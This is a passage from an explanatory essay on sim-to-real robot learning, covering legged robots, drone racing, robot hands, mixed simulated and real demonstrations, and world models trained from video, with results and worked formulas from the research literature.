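This equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and drops to 0.37 when its velocity is wrong by half a metre per second. Other terms subtract points for straining the motors, changing commands abruptly or banging a knee. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) found that when they applied such penalties in full from the start, their robot learned to stay where it was, so they began with very small penalties and raised them gradually.

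Domain randomisation reduces the damage from the reality gap by varying the physics during training, for example by making some simulated floors more slippery than others. Let $\xi$ be a list of physical parameters, such as friction and the weight of the load, and let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution from which the engineers draw them. Training then looks for the policy parameters

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

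The inner expectation is the total reward the policy earns under one set of physics, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The outer expectation averages this over all the sets. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the load from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength by 10 percent either way. Rudin and colleagues also pushed the robots every ten seconds and added sensor noise based on measurements from the real robot.

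A drawback of randomisation is that a way of walking that has to work on both ice and rubber will be too cautious on rubber. The robot could do better if it were told which surface it was on, but that information is available only in the simulator.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, solved this by training two policies. The teacher policy receives privileged information, including the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. It learns by reinforcement learning. The student policy receives only what a real robot can sense, in this case the movements of its own joints and body over the past two seconds. It learns to imitate the teacher by minimising

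$$\lVert \bar{a}-a\rVert^2+\lVert \bar{l}-l\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $a$ are the actions of the teacher and the student, and $\bar{l}$ and $l$ are the networks' internal summaries of the terrain. The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher's action in each situation serves as the correct answer. The student therefore also gets training examples for the awkward positions that its own mistakes lead to.

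Without a teacher, the same kind of student network failed to learn to walk up a slope or climb a step. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces the idea of training a student network with a teacher to an earlier method called "learning by cheating".

The student can infer the friction or the load because these affect how the robot's joints respond to commands. For example, a leg that slips moves further than the same leg on dry concrete. Kumar and colleagues used a separate network to estimate the conditions from the last half second of movement. In simulated tests under changing conditions, their robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of trials, compared with 62.4 percent for a policy trained with randomisation alone and 76.2 percent for one that received the true conditions. The estimates therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing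 the true conditions.

Engineers then copy the student policy to the robot's onboard computer, usually without any further training.

### Walking results from 2019 to 2022

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal to walk on flat floors. Its motors were harder to simulate than its legs because they drive the joints through springs, and several layers of software delay each command. The team moved the robot's feet up and down in waves for less than four minutes, recorded more than a million samples from its 12 joints, and trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce. A policy trained in a simulator with this network worked on the real robot and reached 1.5 metres per second, 25 percent above ANYmal's previous record. When the team used a conventional motor model, which they had tuned for more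 than a week, the robot fell before completing a step. A second policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, including one almost upside down.

Lee and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal on simulated rigid ground only, yet outdoors the robot walked through mud, snow, undergrowth and running water. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the policy controlled two robots during four 60-minute underground missions without a failure. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing, although nobody had programmed this reflex. But the robot could not see the terrain, and the team acknowledged that it would walk off a cliff if told to.

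Kumar and colleagues used the cheaper Unitree A1, the model that Smith's team later trained in the real world. They didn't measure its motors or adjust the simulator to match the robot. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It also carried 12 kg, which was equal to its own weight and twice the largest load in training. It got down a set of trail stairs in 70 percent of trials, although its simulated training included no stairs. These figures are rough, since the indoor tests used only five trials per condition.

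Rudin and colleagues focused mainly on training speed. They trained a policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours in earlier projects. The real robot's map of the ground was much worse than the map in simulation, so they limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the robot vision it could use outdoors. Depth sensors often mislead a walking robot, for example by showing tall grass as solid ground or a shiny floor as a trench. The team trained the student on maps with errors and gaps, so that it learned to rely on the feel of its legs when the map was wrong. The robot could then climb steps of 30.5 cm, whereas the earlier blind policy began to fail at 20 cm. It also hiked a 2.2 km loop on a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of climbing, in 78 minutes,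 compared with the 76 minutes a hiking guide suggests for people. The robot never fell, but the team had to stop to reattach one of its shoes and change the batteries.

### How much simulated practice this takes

Rudin and colleagues adjusted the policy 1,500 times, using 98,304 samples each time, and each robot took 50 actions a second. The total simulated experience was therefore

$$\frac{1{,}500\times 98{,}304}{50}\approx 2.95\text{ million seconds},$$

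or 819 hours, a little under a tenth of a robot-year. The same calculation for Kumar and colleagues, who simulated 1.2 billion steps at 100 a second, gives 139 days. Hwangbo and colleagues report their totals directly.

| Training run | Simulated time | Robot-years | Computing time | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, walking | 9 days | 0.02 | 4 hours | 54 times |
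| Hwangbo and colleagues, getting up | 79 days | 0.22 | 11 hours | 172 times |
| Kumar and colleagues, main policy | 139 days | 0.38 | 24 hours | 139 times |
| Rudin and colleagues, rough ground | 34 days | 0.09 | 20 minutes | 2,500 times |

These totals are surprisingly small. The 819 hours are only two to five times the 180 to 360 hours of practice an infant needs, and 100 physical robots could log them in a little over eight hours. But the robots would spend much of that time falling over and breaking, and engineers have to repeat the training whenever they change the reward. A hundred attempts take 33 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Rudin and colleagues reached, but would take one physical robot more than nine years.

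### Legged robots since 2022

Later work has concentrated on agility. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a robot that chose among several learned skills to cross an obstacle course and used its motors' full strength to climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reported a single policy that handled stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches, using only the robot's own sensors and computer. The robot briefly reached 6 metres per second, but it did so while jumping down from obstacles, so this isn't directly comparable with the 1.5 metres per second that ANYmal ran on a flat floor in 2019. The larger advance is that one policy now covers many skills, whereas Hwangbo and colleagues had to train a separate network for each.

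Rudin and colleagues also used almost the same set-up to train a simulated version of Cassie, a two-legged robot, after adding a reward for standing on one foot. More simulated practice would not fix the hardware faults of commercial humanoids, such as overheating.

### Racing against human champions

Drones fly fast, so a small error in the simulator can cause a crash. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous drone called Swift and raced it against three champion pilots. The pilots wore headsets showing the view from their drones' cameras. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates, and the pilots had a week to practise on it.

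Swift won 15 of the 25 races:

- five of nine against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion
- four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won another international league's world cup
- six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion

It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. It had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead.

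One part of Swift's software estimates the drone's position from its camera and motion sensors. Another part, the policy, turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. It learned from 100 simulated drones flying in parallel, with a reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing. The initial training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes.

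Kaufmann and colleagues corrected the simulator with real data instead of randomising the drone's physics. The trained policy flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. From these flights, the team built one model of the errors in the drone's position estimates and another of the accelerations that the simulator had missed. The second model used only 800 to 1,000 samples. The team then trained the policy for another 20 million simulated steps with both corrections. Repeating the procedure with new flights changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

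Swift relied on more real data than those 50 seconds. The simulator's model of air resistance and similar forces also came from flights on the same track, and its battery and motor model came from flight logs. Kaufmann and colleagues don't say how many hours of flying these models required. Although the policy trained entirely in simulation, Swift still depended on real flights to build the simulator.

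These corrections probably made a large difference. In simulated tests with realistic position errors or air forces, three alternative controllers that lacked the real data, including one trained with domain randomisation, could not complete a lap. Giving the alternatives the same model of position errors helped, but only Swift finished the track reliably.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the races. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and it could sense acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots had faster cameras. They could also keep flying after a crash and cope with changes in the light, neither of which Swift had trained for. Swift's simulator was fitted to one track, so a new track might have required new flights.

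### Why these skills transfer

Robot legs and drone frames are nearly rigid, and physicists have known the equations for rigid bodies for centuries. The things that are hard to model, such as the motors in the walking robot ANYmal or the airflow around a racing drone, are few enough for engineers to measure separately.

Walking and flying also involve few kinds of contact. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and Rudin and colleagues simulated collisions only for the feet, lower legs, knees and body. A drone in flight touches nothing, whereas a hand may touch an object in many places at once, often with soft fingertips. But complicated contact doesn't always prevent transfer to a real robot. ANYmal's policy for getting up worked even though it had to deal with the robot resting on its own legs, in a model with 41 parts that could collide.

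Feedback matters too, because a walking robot can correct the effects of a bad simulator as it goes. Suppose the simulator's mistakes push the robot off course by a distance $d$ at every step, and the policy's corrections leave a fraction $\rho$ of the existing error $e_t$. Then

$$e_{t+1}=\rho e_t+d,$$

and the error settles at $d/(1-\rho)$. With $d$ at 1 mm and $\rho$ at 0.9, the robot ends up 1 cm off course and stays there. Without corrections, it would drift 5 cm every second at 50 steps a second. This may explain why a policy trained on rigid ground could cope with mud. The simulator didn't need to predict how far a foot would sink if the robot could respond after it sank.

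This works only if the robot gets a chance to respond. A walking robot can place its foot 1 cm from the ideal spot and keep going, but a drone that is 1 cm off course can hit a gate. Swift's reliance on measurements from one track suggests that simulators must be more accurate when the margin for error is small.

Finally, the goals are easy to express as rewards. A simulator always has the robot's exact speed and its distance from the next gate. It would be much harder to write a formula for whether a shirt is folded neatly.

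### What people still had to do

Simulation replaced most of the robot's practice, but engineers still had to build the simulator, choose the rewards and test the results. Some of this work needs only a computer:

| Work | Software part | Physical part |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the motors | Train a network to predict their force | Move the robot's legs for a few minutes and record the forces |
| Describing the body (system identification) | Take masses and dimensions from design files and choose how much to vary them | Weigh or test parts where the files are wrong |
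| Setting the reward and the difficulty | Write the terms, adjust their weights and train again | None until the policy reaches a robot |
| Correcting Swift's simulator | Fit models to the flight data | Fly the track under external cameras |
| Final testing | Analyse the failures | Run the robot, repair it and repeat |

Reward tuning took the most skill. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to tune the rewards for a walking policy. The policy for getting up took about a week, largely because safety concerns, such as avoiding violent impacts, were hard to express as a formula. All of this tuning happened in simulation, and language models can already write rewards. At 20 minutes per run, one graphics processor could try 72 versions of a reward a day.

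These projects needed fairly little physical work. On the second day of tests with the robot, Hwangbo and colleagues obtained their published results for making it get up. Kumar and colleagues needed no motor measurements at all. Rudin and colleagues reused their reward unchanged to train policies for an older ANYmal and for one with an arm, although they tested those policies only in simulation.

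Automated researchers would still need some tests on real robots to choose between policies. Hwangbo and colleagues found that two policies could perform equally well in simulation but very differently on the robot, depending on a mathematical function inside the network. They think the worse kind of function can produce extreme commands when the robot gets into a position it didn't encounter in training. A search that compared only simulated scores could easily choose the worse policy, however many versions it tried.

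## Simulation training for hands and object handling

Engineers also train policies for robot hands in simulators with randomised physics, but the results are weaker than for legs and training takes far more simulated time. The legged robot ANYmal learned to cross rough ground in 34 simulated days, whereas OpenAI's robot hand needed about 100 simulated years to learn to turn a block.

### Contact between fingers and objects

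A simulator must compute which surfaces are touching at every time step, and the forces change abruptly when surfaces meet or separate. If it places a mug's handle 2 mm from its real position, a simulated finger may miss the handle or catch on its edge, and the rest of the motion will then differ from what would happen in reality. Simulating a walking robot involves fewer contacts, and the ground doesn't move.

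Fingertips and many objects are also soft, but the usual simulators treat them as rigid. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this simplification in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, where they model OpenAI's robot hand. Their simulator also turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand uses tendons, and it left out the hand's screw holes, which sometimes caught the edge of an object. When they tried a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suspected that the cause was the screw holes or their failure to vary how objects roll in the simulator.

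Jointed objects need even more detail. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) modelled the puzzle as 26 separate pieces with 66 degrees of freedom. When the pieces were perfect cubes, the simulated puzzle was much less tolerant of slightly misaligned faces than a real one. The team fixed this by bevelling every edge by 1.4 mm.

A kitchen contains hundreds of objects that differ in shape, weight and surface. Each task also needs its own test of success, such as whether a mug is on its hook or a pan is clean.

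### How a small friction error drops a jar

Suppose a gripper holds a jar of mass $m$ between two jaws, each pressing with force $N$. If the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the jar stays in place as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg.$$

For a 500-gram jar, $mg$ is 4.9 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, each jaw must press with at least 4.9 newtons, and a policy that has learned to grip gently might use 5.4. That grasp still holds if the real coefficient is 9 percent lower than the simulated one, but the jar slips if it is 10 percent lower. At 20 percent lower, friction supports only 4.3 newtons of the weight, and the jar slides 5 cm in the first 0.3 seconds.

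A grasp looks perfect until it fails. The policy then has a fraction of a second to detect the failure and squeeze harder, whereas a walking robot can correct its next step.

Randomising the friction makes a gripper too cautious, as it does a walking robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied friction by 30 percent in each direction. To hold the jar across that range, a policy would have to press with 7 newtons, 43 percent more than it needs at a coefficient of 0.5. That force is fine for a jar but might crush a paper cup, and a simulator that treats the cup as rigid would never penalise the policy for pressing too hard.

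### Turning objects in the hand, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's early experiments used the Shadow hand, which has 24 joints. Andrychowicz and colleagues placed a block on its palm and trained a policy to turn the block to a random orientation. After each success they set a new target, until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 rotations. Training ran on 6,144 processor cores, which produced about two years of simulated experience an hour. Learning the task took around 3 simulated years with fixed physics and 100 with full randomisation.

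After its extra 97 years of simulated training, the randomised policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in ten trials on the real hand, compared with zero for the policy trained with fixed physics. Memory also helped, since a policy without it achieved only 3.5. After five seconds of simulated handling, the memory could be used to predict correctly in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, so the policy was apparently learning about the block while handling it. But a large reality gap remained, because the randomised policy with memory reached the maximum of 50 rotations in a typical simulated trial. The real hand also kept breaking, and repairs often changed how it behaved.

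In the famous Rubik's Cube project of 2019, a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves. The policy only had to make the robot carry them out, by turning the top face or by flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. This was still difficult to learn. Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy on this one object for several months, which amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated time. That is more than 1,000 times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, and about an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

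"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" used an automatic form of domain randomisation, which starts from one simulated environment and widens the range of each parameter whenever the policy performs well. In ten trials, the best policy completed sequences of 15 face turns 60 percent of the time and sequences of 26 turns 20 percent of the time. No scramble needs more than 26 turns to solve, and most need fewer. However, the cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to estimate those angles from camera images, the success rates fell to 20 percent and zero. A policy trained with randomisation ranges chosen by hand completed neither sequence.

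Nvidia made this kind of training much cheaper. *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used three ordinary cameras and a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's. The best policy trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. It averaged between 20.8 and 27.8 rotations of a block on three test days, compared with 15.2 for OpenAI's camera-based policy of 2018. A version with manually chosen randomisation trained for 42 simulated years in 32 hours, but averaged only 10 to 15.

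The policy learned entirely in simulation, but the team used the real hand to improve the network that located the block. They recorded block positions for which the network was unreliable, recreated them in the simulator and rendered more training images of them.

*Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to objects that were not used in training. With one depth camera, the robot hand typically turned a new object to the target orientation in about seven seconds. It could also do this facing downwards, holding the object up while turning it. This is closer to ordinary handling than turning a block on an open palm, although the task still involved only one object and an exact target orientation.

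### Policies trained only in simulation in 2026

More recent projects cover picking up, moving and using objects. The largest described here, *MolmoB0T* (2026) from the research institute Ai2, trained a vision-language-action model on simulated demonstrations alone. *Zero-HLM* (2026) did the same for a humanoid that has to walk to an object before handling it. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) started from a model that predicts future camera images. *AffordSim* (2026) generated demonstrations of tasks, such as pouring, in which it matters where the robot grips the object. *DexSim2Real* (2026) used a large pretrained model to choose the randomisation.

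| Project | Tasks on the real robot | Success | Real data used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking and placing objects | 79.2% of 120 trials | None from robots |
| *MolmoB0T* | Pulling doors open | 2 of 9 trials | None from robots |
| *DexSim2Real* | Six tasks, including stacking and tool use | 78.2% | No demonstrations |
| *Zero-HLM* | Three humanoid tasks | 66.7% | None from robots |
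| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* | Handling objects with one arm | 35% | No demonstrations |
| *AffordSim* | Placing, pouring and hanging | 25% | No demonstrations, but a 3D reconstruction of the workspace |

The MolmoB0T result is the most striking because it beat Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data and succeeded in 39.2 percent of the same trials. A copy of the older π0 design trained on MolmoB0T's simulated data also did much better than the original π0, which had learned from real robots. The design was the same, so the data must explain most of the difference.

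I would be cautious about generalizing from this result. The team that built the simulated dataset also ran the comparison, on the kind of task the dataset covers. That task involved picking up rigid objects, which Goldberg says can be simulated fairly well. The robot trained in simulation did much worse on doors, grasping the handle in only four of nine trials, although hardware faults interfered with some of them. In *AffordSim*, the best policy put a banana on a plate 40 percent of the time but hung a mug on a rack only 10 percent of the time. The phrase "no real data" is also not quite literal, because MolmoB0T's policy started from a model that had already learned from a large collection of images and text.

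*Zero-HLM* compares simulated and real demonstrations more directly. The humanoid succeeded 43.3 percent of the time with 100 simulated demonstrations of each task and 46.7 percent with 100 real ones, so at that scale simulated demonstrations were nearly as effective. The 66.7 percent in the table came from 800 simulated demonstrations per task. When the researchers moved the table, the objects or the robot's starting point, the policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the one trained on 100 real demonstrations. Training on 800 real demonstrations might have worked as well, but someone would have had to record them.

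The other two results are harder to interpret. The method in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer* beat policies trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task, but those policies used a different design, so the difference in data may not explain the result. *DexSim2Real* reports a remarkably small reality gap, with 96.8 percent success at picking and placing in simulation and 92.3 percent on the robot. It also says its gains were largest on tasks with a lot of contact. But on one of those tasks, turning an object in the hand, it beat a rival method by 9.4 percentage points, less than its average gain of 13.1 points over that method. I would want someone else to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

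### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Robotics groups can also train one policy on both kinds of demonstration at once. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied this with a single task, in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table into a target position. A person recorded the real demonstrations by remote control, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. Training minimised

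$$L = \alpha L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{sim}},$$

where $L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{sim}}$ are the policy's errors on the two datasets and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the real one gets. The team tried several values of $\alpha$, with either 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations, and tested each policy 20 times on the real robot.

| Real demonstrations | Successes without simulation | Successes with the best mixture |
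|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement |

Adding simulation to 10 real demonstrations therefore worked better than recording 40 more real ones, and adding it to 50 worked nearly as well as recording another 100. With only 20 trials per policy, these counts could easily be off by a few, but the effect is too large to be luck. Real data was still essential, and even a tiny share made a large difference, because performance fell sharply when the team brought its weight close to zero.

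To find out where the benefit levels off, Wei and colleagues built a second, more realistic simulator to stand in for the real world, which allowed them to test each policy 200 times. Success rose as they added simulated demonstrations, up to 4,000 of them, but eventually flattened out. It flattened out at a higher level when they had more demonstrations from the stand-in world. Over most of the range, the policy's average squared error in predicting actions followed

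$$E \propto S^{-0.285}R^{-0.587},$$

where $S$ is the number of simulated demonstrations and $R$ the number from the stand-in world. Doubling $R$ reduces the error by a third. Getting the same reduction from simulation alone takes about 4.2 times as many simulated demonstrations. That could be a good bargain, since a computer generates them without an operator, but it stops being one at the plateau.

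The plateau probably comes from how the policy uses the two datasets. On the real robot, most of its actions resembled the real demonstrations, and it relied on the simulated ones only when it reached a position that the real ones had not covered. Once the simulated data covers those positions, adding more of it helps little.

This experiment also bears on Levine's claim that surrogate data helps only when a model can't distinguish it from real data. Wei and colleagues could decode from the internal states of their best policies whether the input was real or simulated, yet those policies still benefited from the simulated data. In the stand-in experiments, making the simulated images match perfectly slightly reduced success, because the physics still differed and the policy no longer had a way to identify which physics applied. Adding a label that identified the source restored performance.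 Levine may still be right about human video, where the body differs as well as the physics, but his third condition looks too strict for simulation of the same robot.

Differences in physics affected the policy more than differences in appearance. When the team removed the physical differences between the two simulators, the policy did 15.5 percent better. Wrong colours hurt its performance much less than a wrong centre of mass. The team expects physics to matter less when the robot holds the object firmly, since a pushed block can slide and turn in ways that a gripped one cannot.

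### What automated researchers could do without a robot

The main work in simulated training is making the physics accurate enough and building varied scenes and tasks. Automated researchers seem likely to first reduce the work of building scenes and tasks, because it is nearly all software.

MolmoB0T's pipeline already does much of this work. For each demonstration, it selects one of more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes, adds objects from public libraries and varies the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. A scripted planner then tries one grasp after another until the robot completes the task. The pipeline produced 1.7 million demonstrations without a human operator.

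Building more scenes may not help much. The MolmoB0T team trained policies to pick up objects using different versions of the dataset, then gave each policy 30 trials on the real robot. Success rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 50,000. Increasing the number of object types from 10 to 100 soon stopped helping, and adding more scenes made little difference. The range of tasks limits this pipeline, since the planner needs a script for each one. Automated researchers could write many more scripts for jobs such as loading a shelf. Scripting a task like tying a rubbish bag would be harder because it would require predicting how the plastic folds, and MolmoB0T's simulator covers only rigid and jointed objects.

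Automated researchers could also do part of the work of making simulated physics accurate. Automatic randomisation has already replaced months of adjusting parameters by hand. Wider randomisation can make up for measurements that nobody has taken, but it requires more simulated practice. OpenAI's block policy needed about 33 times as much. The extra practice matters less now that eight graphics processors can simulate more than a year of it in an hour. Automated researchers could also write faster contact simulators and check them against slower, more exact ones without using a robot.

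But even an exact simulator needs accurate values for physical properties, and computation alone can't supply some of them, such as how slippery a particular rubber fingertip has become after a month of use. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, found that the joints moved differently, and corrected the model, which improved performance significantly. They matched the simulated Rubik's Cube to the real one only roughly and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining differences, so the need for measurement varies from one part of a system to another.

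Randomisation also can't supply a feature that the simulator lacks. For example, varying the friction of a smooth simulated palm won't add the screw holes in the real one, which engineers found out about by watching a block get stuck.

Simulated scores did not reveal the difference between two of Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policies, and they can even rank the worse network first. Akkaya and colleagues trained two networks to locate the Rubik's Cube, one with randomisation and one without. The network trained without it had an average error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. The network trained with randomisation did worse in simulation, with an error of 6.5 degrees, but its error on real images was only 7.8 degrees.

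The ranking doesn't always flip like this. In *AffordSim*, five policies ranked in the same order on the real arm as in simulation, though with ten trials per task some of the differences could be chance. Policies trained on real data can also score lower in a simulator than they would on a real robot. π0.5 averaged 10 percent in MolmoB0T's simulated tests, which suggests that a simulator's errors can hurt these policies in simulation, just as they can hurt simulation-trained policies in reality. A few dozen trials on a real robot would usually expose a mistake as large as the one with the Rubik's Cube.

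## Learning from video and learned world models

Simulators leave out whatever engineers didn't think to include, such as the screw holes in OpenAI's robot hand. World models learn from recordings instead, so nobody has to write down the physics. Plastic bags and wet dishes are hard to simulate, but people have filmed many of them. The main difficulty is that video contains no motor commands.

### Recovering actions from video

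Let $o_t$ be the camera image at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken. A world model estimates

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next image, given the current image and the action. An inverse dynamics model estimates

$$p(a_t\mid o_t,o_{t+1}),$$

the probability that a particular action turned the first image into the second. Engineers can train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of robot recordings and then use it to add action labels to video that has none.

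Video of people needs an extra step because a hand is not a gripper. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, used recordings in which software had tracked the person's hands. They described each hand with eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation, and one for how far the hand was open. The last number depends on the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

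$$g=\frac{d-d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}}-d_{\text{closed}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose a clip shows someone reaching for a mug. Between two frames, the wrist moves 2 cm forward and the gap between thumb and finger narrows from 8 cm to 6 cm. If the gap is 2 cm when the hand is closed and 10 cm when it is open, the hand's opening $g$ falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The clip now has an action label a gripper could follow, which is to move 2 cm forward while closing from three-quarters open to half open.

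With that label, the clip can help train three kinds of model. A world model receives the first frame and the action, and learns to predict the second frame. An inverse dynamics model receives both frames and learns to predict the action. A policy receives the first frame and the instruction "pick up the mug", and learns to predict the action. When the policy controls a robot, a conventional program calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place.

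The label omits forces and the movements of the other three fingers. Hand tracking also fails often. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000. Among other things, they removed clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped, or the person was mostly idle.

Latent actions avoid the need to track hands. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained one network to compress the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, the latent action. A second network had to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those numbers. Since 32 numbers can't describe a whole image, the first network learned to record mainly what had moved. In the mug clip, the numbers might encode a hand moving forward and closing. But they have no units and no robot can execute them, so engineers still need recordings from the robot to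 connect the model to the robot's motors.

These labels seem to be essential. Gao and colleagues pretrained their world model in different ways and measured how closely its predictions matched real video of a humanoid robot. On one test set, human video without action labels didn't help. The match was 19.92 decibels with it and 19.95 without any human video (higher is better). The match rose to 20.34 with latent actions and 20.47 with precisely tracked hands, so latent actions provided three-quarters of the benefit of precise tracking. Even precise tracking helped only a little, as its gain of half a decibel is about an 11 percent reduction in squared error.

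Labels made a larger difference to robot performance. Ma and colleagues pretrained policies on the same 1,000 hours of video with and without hand-motion labels, then trained them on demonstrations from a simulated robot. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, the policy pretrained without labels succeeded in 13.0 percent of trials, compared with 34.8 percent for the one pretrained with labels on half of the video. Training for longer on the unlabelled video barely helped. *OpenWAM* (2026), which describes another policy trained on human and robot data, also concludes that the field needs data with precise action labels.

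Another way to connect video with actions is to train a model to predict the paths that points on objects will follow through space. In *$\mu_0$* (2026), adding features from such a model raised a policy's success rate from 10.6 to 25.6 percent when the network that produced the actions was small. When that network was twice as large, the success rate rose only from 28.3 to 30.3 percent. Some of the benefit researchers attribute to video may therefore come from making up for a small action network.

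### Policies that predict video

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, built from models pretrained on images and text. Such a model can recognise a mug but has had little chance to learn how one moves when pushed. World-action models start instead from a pretrained video or world model, and predict both what the camera will see and what the robot should do. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* describes two designs. In one, a model generates the future video and a second model works out the actions from it, while in the other a single model produces both together.

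DreamZero, the single-model policy that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) present in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, shows why this might save robot data. If $c$ is the instruction, the joint prediction separates into two parts:

$$p(o_{\text{future}},a\mid o_{\text{past}},c)=p(o_{\text{future}}\mid o_{\text{past}},c)\;p(a\mid o_{\text{past}},o_{\text{future}}).$$

The first part is video prediction, which a model can learn from ordinary captioned video. The second is inverse dynamics, which means learning which commands produce a given movement. This requires robot data, but it is a narrower problem because the video model can already roughly predict how, for example, a shoelace comes undone.

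Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, started from a model pretrained on web video. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with a two-armed robot in 22 environments, then tested it in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. On ten tasks from the training data, it made 62.2 percent of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4 percent for the best vision-language-action model. On ten new tasks, including ironing and untying shoelaces, it made 39.5 percent, compared with 16.3 percent. The vision-language-action models had trained on thousands of additional hours of robot data.

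These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. In a separate test with a single-armed robot, DreamZero made 49 percent progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5 percent of them.

The team also filmed people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks for a total of 12 minutes. With training on this video, which had no action labels, the two-armed robot's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the difference could be chance. However, twenty minutes of video from another robot produced a similar increase, which makes a real effect more likely.

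Most of DreamZero's failures occurred because it predicted the wrong video and the robot faithfully followed it, so Ye and colleagues expect better video models to produce better policies. In other systems, the step from video to action seems to be weaker. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* that a robot could almost never execute the model's predictions. When they used a separate inverse dynamics model to turn the predictions into actions, the robot succeeded 47 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

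Predicting video also takes a lot of computation. DreamZero originally needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team reduced this to 0.15 seconds, but only with two expensive data-centre processors. They also say the policy struggles with tasks that require sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

### Planning with predicted outcomes

A robot can also use a world model to compare actions before it tries them. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that predicts a numerical summary of the next image instead of every pixel. The robot considers several possible sequences of actions, predicts the summary $\hat z(a)$ that each would lead to, and chooses

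$$a^*=\arg\min_a\lVert \hat z(a)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert,$$

where $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the summary of an image of the desired result.

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a model that was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It then learned the effects of a robot's actions from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, without rewards or task labels. Robot arms using the model could then grasp and move objects in new environments without training on the particular task. However, people supplied the subgoals, so the robots did not have to work out the steps of a task themselves.

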